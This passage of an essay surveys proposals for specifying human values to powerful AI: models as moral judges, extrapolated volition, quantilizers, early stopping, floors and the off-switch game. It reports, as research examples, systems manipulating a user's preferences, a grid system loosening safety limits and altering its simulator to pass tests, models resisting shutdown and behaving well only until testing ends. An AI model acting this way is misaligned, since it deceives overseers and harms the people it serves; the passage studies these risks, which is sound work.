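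One commenter summed up Barnett's answer as a very short goal, which was to call GPT and follow its judgement of what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could use all the information the system had.

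This makes the model a better adviser than the stranger, but the system must still be motivated to follow the advice. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to think that understanding a concept helps. Evolution could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because for most of history nobody had the concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in their training, so later training can use those concepts. He thinks this makes human concepts more likely to shape AI systems' motives but does not guarantee it, and he still expects those motives to be strange in important ways.

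The model in Luthra's experiments affirmed delusions that it was able to criticise, which is some evidence that models don't always act on what they know. This shows that asking a model for its judgement is not always a reliable way to find out how it will behave. It doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal of its own.

### Cases that people disagree about

Even if a system always followed the model's judgements, those judgements would need to be right about the states the system could create. Researchers have mostly tested models on dilemmas that people can easily picture.

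In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked ten models for a verdict on each dilemma, as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared how often people and models judged the behaviour acceptable.

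The models matched people closely when at least nine in ten people agreed. The gap between models and people grew as people disagreed more, and was about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and about 30 for a panel of different models when people were almost evenly split. Models often gave the same verdict every time even when people were split, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

These figures make the models look worse than they are. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 10 points away from people when 90% of them agreed, and 50 points away when they were evenly split, without giving an unpopular answer. The study therefore shows that the models understate how much people disagree, not that they give unpopular answers.

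Models and people differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. Models appealed to a narrower set of values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Well-being made up 10.9% of the models' mentions and 2.2% of people's, and autonomy 22.3% against 5.5%. A system that used the models' proportions as weights would prioritise autonomy and well-being much more than the people on the forum seem to, and the many values outside the top ten much less. But how often someone mentions a value is a poor guide to how much of something else they would give up for it.

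Other work has found that models exaggerate people's preferences. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study by Takemoto in which larger models largely matched people's average preferences. But where people leaned one way, the models chose that way almost every time. A maximiser that learned from such a model might treat a mild preference for sparing the young as close to an absolute rule.

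Models' judgements can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) placed morally irrelevant material, either emotionally positive or negative, before a dilemma. Models were less likely to choose the kinder action after negative material and more likely to after positive material. People behave similarly, and some experiments suggest that even the smell of cinnamon rolls can affect their moral judgements. This sensitivity is dangerous in a judge that a powerful system consults, because the system could get a better score by controlling what the judge reads first.

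None of these tests requires a model to compare a galaxy of hedonium with a hundred billion ordinary lives. Such a test would be hard to mark, because people disagree about the answer and few have thought much about it. Existing words may not fit some of the options. If a system could merge two people's memories so that each remembered the other's childhood, it is unclear whether "love" would describe how they then felt about each other, and it may not be possible to settle this from the writings of people who never faced the question.

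Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a test of whether good behaviour extends beyond the cases used in training. Developers divide their intentions into many separate requirements, train a system on some, and measure how badly it violates others it has never seen. The simplest version estimates the difference between the system's results on the training requirements and the new ones to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, with probability 1 − δ. This requires 8 log(4/δ)/ε² new requirements and 1/ε examples of each. For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, developers would need about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples of each.

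This is practical for driving, where engineers can write thousands of requirements about stop signs and cyclists. However, the guarantee covers only new requirements drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones. If nobody knows how to write a requirement about merged memories, the pool won't contain one, so passing the test gives no evidence about merged memories.

### What we would want if we had thought about it

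Perhaps the system could work out how people would judge these cases after thinking about them properly. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means that the system acts where these extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict.

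In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Most people would hand him box B. The proposal applies the same reasoning to everything. If people who value only pleasure would change their minds after a thousand years of thought, the system acts on their later view. The proposal is like an informed desire theory applied to all of humanity, and its advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance whether hedonism is true.

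The diamond case is easy because the man has one goal and one false belief. Usually, a person who reflects and learns more could come to want different lives, depending on what he experiences first. One example is the orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. If he studies theology for twenty years and then visits a city, he may find it shallow and go home. If he spends those twenty years in the city, falls in love and then visits the monastery, he may feel that he had a lucky escape.

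Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one side. A system that extrapolates a person's wishes has to pick an order for the questions and arguments, and that order may determine the result.

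One remedy is for the system to act only on conclusions that a person would reach by almost every route. That would be enough to give the man his diamond, and probably to cure the monk's toothache, but not to decide whether the monk should leave. For that, the system also needs a standard for which changes of mind are improvements. If the monk wants to leave because he has learned something, his new wish should count, but not if he wants to leave because he is exhausted or a clever friend has worn him down. To distinguish these cases, the system needs a theory of what counts as a mistake in reasoning, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it cannot infer from behaviour alone.

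People may also continue to disagree. Carlsmith thinks nobody has shown that human values would converge. If the system acts only when all eight billion people's improved wishes agree, one fanatic could stop it from curing malaria. Lowering the requirement to 95% solves that problem but lets the system override 400 million people. Someone has to choose the threshold before the system has any improved wishes to consult.

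Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider a more general doubt about the many AI proposals that take human preferences as the target. Evolution shaped those preferences by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If that gives us no reason to think our deepest values are correct, reflecting on them may only make them more consistent. A subjectivist can answer that what is good for people depends on what they care about, so their values need not be correct in any further sense.

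Extrapolated volition may be a higher standard than safety requires. Barnett regards it as something to hope for in a world that has already solved the other problems. He quotes Yudkowsky as writing that he worries about stopping an AI from killing everyone, not about matching human values exactly. The standard is relevant if a system will maximise the result and nobody can correct it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

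Inverse reinforcement learning and extrapolated volition both aim to give people what they want, or would want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such approaches *preferentist*. Preferentists think preferences represent what people value, that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI should do the same for one person's preferences or for everyone's combined.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. Suppose a system learns that Ana prefers visiting her elderly father to going to the cinema. To find a good substitute for the visits, it would also need her reason for going. A delivery service would free her evening if she goes because he can't carry his shopping, but not if she goes because she loves him.

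They also doubt that a single number can represent what one person wants. Like Chang, they think some values are hard to compare, and they note that preferences change over time and between situations. A person may want another drink at midnight and prefer sobriety at breakfast, so the goal of matching her preferences does not settle which one to serve.

Their alternative is to align each system with the standards for its role, as we do with people. A good teacher neither gives pupils whatever they ask for nor tries to maximise the world's happiness. A tax program needs to be accurate and discreet, but it does not need a view about love. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which would differ between systems.

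For narrow tasks, this removes most of the need for a definition. It works less well for a general assistant, which people consult about their marriages as well as their taxes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such a system should follow the ideal of a good assistant. But a good assistant presumably cares how its user's life goes, so the designer must still give it some idea of well-being. That idea can be much rougher than the one a maximiser would need, since a human assistant can be excellent without being able to rank every possible life.

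Another approach is to ask people about their values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tested a method that produces a *moral graph*. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in a good answer, and turns their reply into a short description of a value. Participants then read about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Each judgement that one value is wiser than another in a particular situation adds a link to the graph. The highest-ranked values then guide the AI's answers.

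They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had designated them as experts.

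The result is encouraging because people who disagree about abortion often agree about what a good adviser would notice. Unlike a single set of weights, a graph also records the situation in which each value applies. But people can find a process fair and still be wrong about the question. The trial covered three topics in one country and did not include training a model on the graph, so it does not show what would happen if a system optimised hard for the values at the top of the graph.

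In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go further in leaving the choice to users. The researchers, from several universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that most safety research aims to keep AI from doing harm and leaves out helping people to flourish. They would let individuals and communities decide what a system should help them with, rather than impose one idea of the good life, and they propose many centres of oversight instead of one. One person might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, while another authorises theirs to remind them of their long-term goals.

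They distinguish this from giving people whatever they want, because a person can ask for help in resisting a temptation. They also warn against treating well-being as a single thing to maximise, although the paper's summary lists "maximizing human flourishing" among the ways to fix current problems. Declining to choose one theory avoids imposing a mistake on everyone. But most people never change a default setting, so the company that writes the default will still influence many lives. An AI that people talk to every day may also influence the goals they choose for themselves.

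### Preferences that the system changes

Suppose Nadia wants to see her friends four evenings a week but manages only two. A system that helps run her life tries to maximise the number of evenings she gets as a percentage of the number she wants. It could reorganise her work so that she sees them three times a week. Or it could keep mentioning how tired she looks after going out, until she wants only one evening a week and gets it.

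| | Evenings she wants | Evenings she gets | Satisfaction by her current wants | Satisfaction by her original wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| After reorganising her work | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| After lowering her wants | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |

Lowering her wants gets the highest score, although she sees her friends half as often as she did at the start. This can happen without anyone intending it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a milder case, in which a system shows people manipulative adverts and infers from their purchases that they must really like the products.

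Making the system doubt whether new wants should count may not prevent this. Suppose it gives them only a 1% chance of counting. Lowering Nadia's wants to one evening then has an expected score of 25.75%, so the system prefers to reorganise her work. But it can do better still by reorganising her work *and* persuading her to want only the three evenings she then gets. That scores 75% if her original wants count and 100% if her new ones do, for an expected score of 75.25%. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that even a tiny chance that implanted wants count gives the system a reason to implant some, as long as they are easy to satisfy and don't interfere much with the original ones.

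If the system counts only Nadia's original wants, it has no reason to lower them. But her wants may change, as they did for the boy who grew out of wanting to be a firefighter, and the system might keep arranging evenings out for her years after she has had children and would rather stay in.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a different test, under which a system overrides someone's wants if it puts them in a situation where they behave in ways that are very bad by the standard of those wants. By this test, turning Nadia into someone who stays in is correctly classed as an override. But she, like everyone else, already falls short of what she wants, and the test has no natural starting point. Leaving her to make her own mistakes therefore overrides her wants as much as causing new ones would. A system that wanted to avoid overriding her might take over her decisions, or alter her mind so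 that she pursued her goals perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet include self-determination.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences can change. Each either allowed some influence the person would not want or made the system too cautious to be much use. For example, an assistant that must never affect what Nadia wants could not introduce her to a new friend, because the friendship might change what she wants.

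## Limiting how hard the objective is pursued

A definition learned from people will still contain mistakes, but the worst results in the last few sections came from systems that maximised a mistaken score. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names two technical obstacles to making AI safe: specifying the right objective, and designing systems that behave acceptably even when the objective is slightly wrong. If designers could overcome the second obstacle, a rough definition of happiness might be enough.

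### Good enough

Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for accepting any option that meets a set standard. Suppose a town council asks a system to raise residents' average happiness from 6 to at least 7 out of 10. A new park and better buses might raise it to 7.1, while electrodes in everyone's brain would raise it to 10. Both plans meet the standard, so the outcome depends on how the system chooses between them. If it takes the cheapest plan, or the one most certain to work, it is maximising again, and electrodes may be cheaper and more reliable than buses. The system could also build a maximiser to do the job, since a maximiser would easily reach 7.

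A *target range* adds an upper limit. The council could ask for an average between 7 and 8, which would rule out permanent ecstasy, but the system could still use electrodes on a lower setting. It might also never finish. Measurements are imperfect, so there is always some chance that the average has drifted out of the range. A system that maximises the probability of staying inside it therefore has a reason to keep checking and to remove anything that might disturb the readings, such as elections. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine asked for exactly a million paperclips, which could go on counting them. If the upper limit applied to each resident separately, the system would also have a reason to make people less happy on occasions such as weddings.

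### Drawing from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of limit in a 2016 paper. MIRI's 2015 announcement of it, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximiser built to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the *quantilizer*, starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as careful human planners, would take each action. The system ranks these actions by its objective, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random.

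Suppose the town's planners are equally likely to produce any of a million proposals, one of which would cause a disaster that the objective doesn't measure. The planners would choose that proposal one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer ranks the proposals by expected happiness and picks one at random from the top 10,000. If the disastrous proposal is among them, the quantilizer picks it one time in 10,000, and otherwise never. The disaster is therefore at most 1/q, or 100, times as likely as it would be with the planners.

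The same reasoning works for any kind of hidden harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and c(a) the harm it does, which is never less than zero. The quantilizer's probability of choosing a, Q(a), is at most γ(a)/q. Adding up over all actions,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Nobody needs to know what the harm is or which actions cause it. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey (2019) recounts Jessica Taylor's further proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee. If a strategy favours one action more heavily than this, all the harm might come from that action.

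Choosing q means weighing better scores against greater risk. If the scores in the base distribution follow a bell curve, the figures for the town's disaster are:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

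Moving from the best hundredth to the best ten-thousandth improves the average score by about half but raises the limit on expected harm 100-fold. The smallest safe fraction, q, is the base distribution's expected harm divided by the amount of harm people would accept. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate either number.

Quantilizing also gives some protection against wireheading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers a system that can settle in any state it likes, but whose reward signal is wrong in some of them. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 states, a faulty meter shows the top reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. A maximiser looks for a reading of 1 and may well settle in a faulty state. A quantilizing system picks at random among the states that read at least 0.9. If there are 1,000 of these, a tenth are faulty, so its expected true reward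 is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and this minimum would be higher if fewer states were faulty.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. To learn that planners cause a disaster only once in a million proposals, someone would need records of millions of proposals. People's actions may also be safe partly because colleagues catch their mistakes, and a system that acts faster than anyone can check would lose that protection.

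Small risks also add up. A system that runs a 1-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Harm that comes from a combination of actions is even harder to limit. If the system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.01, it could follow a particular sequence up to 100^10 times as often as the planners would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of quantilization for systems that act over many steps, and finds that computing what to do is not fundamentally harder than in ordinary optimisation. This version still assumes a limit on the expected harm of the base distribution.

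A small q can be disastrous if the base distribution includes dangerous proposals that score highly. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is to hand the town over to a maximiser, and these proposals score highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 will always choose one of them. The proof also assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If the objective misses large benefits as well as large harms, the two can cancel out across the base distribution, so that it looks harmless on average even though the top-scoring actions have only the harms.

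A quantilizer also never takes an action that its base distribution wouldn't produce. It can find a proposal as good as the best of a hundred from a planner, but it won't produce a cure for dementia if no planner would ever think of one. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Chatbot developers already use a looser restraint. During training, they subtract points when a model moves far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that whether this works depends on the kind of error in the objective. In its model, the score is true value plus an error. If the two are independent and both are *light-tailed*, like people's heights, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, like wealth, a few cases are far larger than the rest. The system can then get an enormous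 score from a few answers with extreme errors, while true value ends up no higher than at the start. The same is true of a quantilizer as q shrinks, since it draws at random from everything above a threshold that keeps rising.

### Stopping in time

*Early stopping* limits how long a system optimises rather than which actions it can choose. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, answers improved and then got worse, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most of the benefit.

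Neth proposes "chill optimization" for cases in which nobody can measure true value but people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They build the best proxy they can, let the system pursue it, stop when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This may never reach the best outcome, and it will not improve anything if things get worse from the start, but it prevents a long decline.

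In his example of happiness and beauty, stopping at the first sign of decline would secure nearly all the possible value, but waiting until beauty had fallen by a full point would cancel the gain.

Neth doubts that people would always notice in time. When value has many parts that nobody can measure, it may be hard to tell whether things are improving overall, and the effects may be delayed. People may also misjudge the cause, since a system might be doing good while a natural disaster makes everything worse, or doing damage that an economic boom hides. Institutions can also have legal or other reasons to carry on. Facebook, for example, was still correcting its formula about two years after users told it their feeds had got worse.

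Stopping also requires the system to accept being switched off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role play. He still thinks that getting systems to accept it is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation. Cross and colleagues suggest that quantilizers might be easier to redirect than maximisers, which could try to evade correction. A system might also behave well only until testing ends. *Embedded Agency* warns that deliberate manipulation of a proxy is especially hard to observe while optimisation is weak, so good early behaviour is limited evidence of how a stronger system will behave.

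### Floors that no gain can offset

Floors can also protect people from a maximiser whose objective leaves something out. In Neth's example, maximising happiness alone produced a true value of 4.25 out of a possible 6.64. Requiring at least 2 points of beauty would have raised that to 6, and requiring at least 3 would have raised it to 6.58. Enforcing a floor takes less information than weighing beauty against happiness, since someone only has to judge whether there is enough beauty.

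A floor protects only what somebody thought to list. If the council sets floors for health, income and friendship, the system may still sacrifice people's privacy. The system can also meet a badly measured floor without providing the thing itself, for instance by arranging friendships between people who dislike each other.

Uncertainty makes absolute floors difficult to apply. Building a hospital carries a small risk that a crane will fall and kill someone, so a rule that forbids any chance of a preventable death forbids the hospital. If the system must instead minimise the chance of breaking a floor before considering anything else, it will use all its resources to reduce that chance, even from one in a billion to one in two billion. In practice, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which reintroduces a trade-off.

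### Deferring to people

A system that is uncertain whether its objective is right has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it gives a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the people affected and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system asks first, and people can tell whether the plan is good, they will approve it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so asking has an expected value of 6. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of reasoning, in a model called the *off-switch game*, to explain why such a system would let people switch it off.

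The system has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the plan is good and thinks people misjudge plans 5% of the time. Going ahead has an expected value of 9.7, compared with about 9.4 for asking, so the system goes ahead. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a system with a mistaken objective can be confident too. Neth doubts that uncertainty guarantees that a system will let people switch it off. A system might also influence the answer it gets. In Nadia's case, it could talk her out of wanting to see her friends.

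### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human values an unrestrained maximiser would need. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions and are fixed before the system learns about the world.

They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of leaving things to a system with no knowledge, such as a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and does no harm. The much lower one is the expected value when a very capable system maximises an arbitrary objective, so the danger comes from competence. In one of their examples, a system that runs software for an electricity grid has to reduce power cuts and pass simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts happen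 because sensors shut down equipment to protect it, so the system loosens the sensors' safety limits and then changes the simulator so that its software still passes.

Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain. Roughly, the minimum is the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover. It has to cover many because nobody knows in advance which of them the system will be able to bring about. If describing one outcome takes a terabyte, and the system could bring about any particular outcome in only one world in a million, the objective needs about a million terabytes.

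The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values don't fit this assumption, since anyone who objects to electrodes in Paris will also object to them in Rome. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same value. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so grouping them doesn't reduce the number of alternatives the objective has to cover. But this version still assumes that one group's value reveals nothing about another's. The result is therefore more convincing for an objective that amounts to a list of good outcomes than for one that captures the principles behind them.

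A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, supports restraint. However little information people can provide, some combination of objective and level of optimisation does better than the harmless, ignorant system, unless all its possible policies are equally good. The theorem does not provide a way to find the right level, and the improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues mention that developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early and by keeping a model close to its original behaviour, but they acknowledge that both methods also limit how much good a system can do. They hope that systems which keep learning what people want while they work could avoid this limitation, but they have not proved it.

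### What restraint gives up

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to think the loss would be very large. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. A moral view is *fussy* if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely (less than 1%, say) when humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. The more likely such futures are according to a view, the more *easygoing* it is.

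A quantilizer is poorly suited to a fussy view. Suppose its base distribution consists of the futures that people might produce without special effort, and one in a million of these is mostly great. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer will reach a mostly great future at most one time in 10,000, because the limit that protects people from rare disasters also applies to rare successes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible views of value are fussy, meaning that a future must meet narrow conditions to achieve most of the value possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. To achieve most of the possible value, a civilisation would also have to use those resources in almost exactly the best way,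 since the best experiences may be many times better than merely good ones.

Among views that limit how much value the future can have, those that count good and bad things separately are still fussy, because they allow almost no suffering in a mostly great future. Those that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit are easygoing, but they have a strange consequence. A million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things would together be no better than extinction, yet adding one happy solar system could make the whole future mostly great.

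An easygoing liberal can reply that most of what matters is people living the lives they want, in peace and plenty. On this view, Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia is already mostly great, so restraint that led there would lose less than half of the possible value. Most people would probably refuse to trade that utopia for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction, which makes them easygoing by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition. Their survey of moral views also covers only those that can rank every pair of futures, which leaves out anyone who agrees with Chang about parity.

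They illustrate what is at stake with two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The values they suggest for each outcome, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, give these totals if dystopia is as bad as a future can be:

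| Moral view | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no limits | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Value has an upper and a lower limit | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Value has only an upper limit | 0.77 | −999.3 |

These illustrative numbers show that the choice depends heavily on both how bad the worst futures are and how good the best ones are. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that someone unsure which view is right could favour either option, depending on how they weigh the views.

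Even if only a narrow range of futures is any good, that is a weak argument for maximising a rough definition, because a maximiser with a slightly wrong objective will probably miss that range too, and may leave nobody able to try again. A restrained system could give people time to improve the definition, so keeping options open may matter more at first than getting close to the best future. If people later agreed on what to aim for, they could pursue it then, and would have lost only what they would have gained by starting sooner.

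Delay can do great harm, especially to people who are ill or in misery while others deliberate. Holding back a system also doesn't keep every option open. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first people to settle space could claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever reach, and that the first generation able to lock in its values might do so after hardly examining them. Keeping options open might therefore require preventing other people from closing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing and stifle the freedom it needs to make progress.
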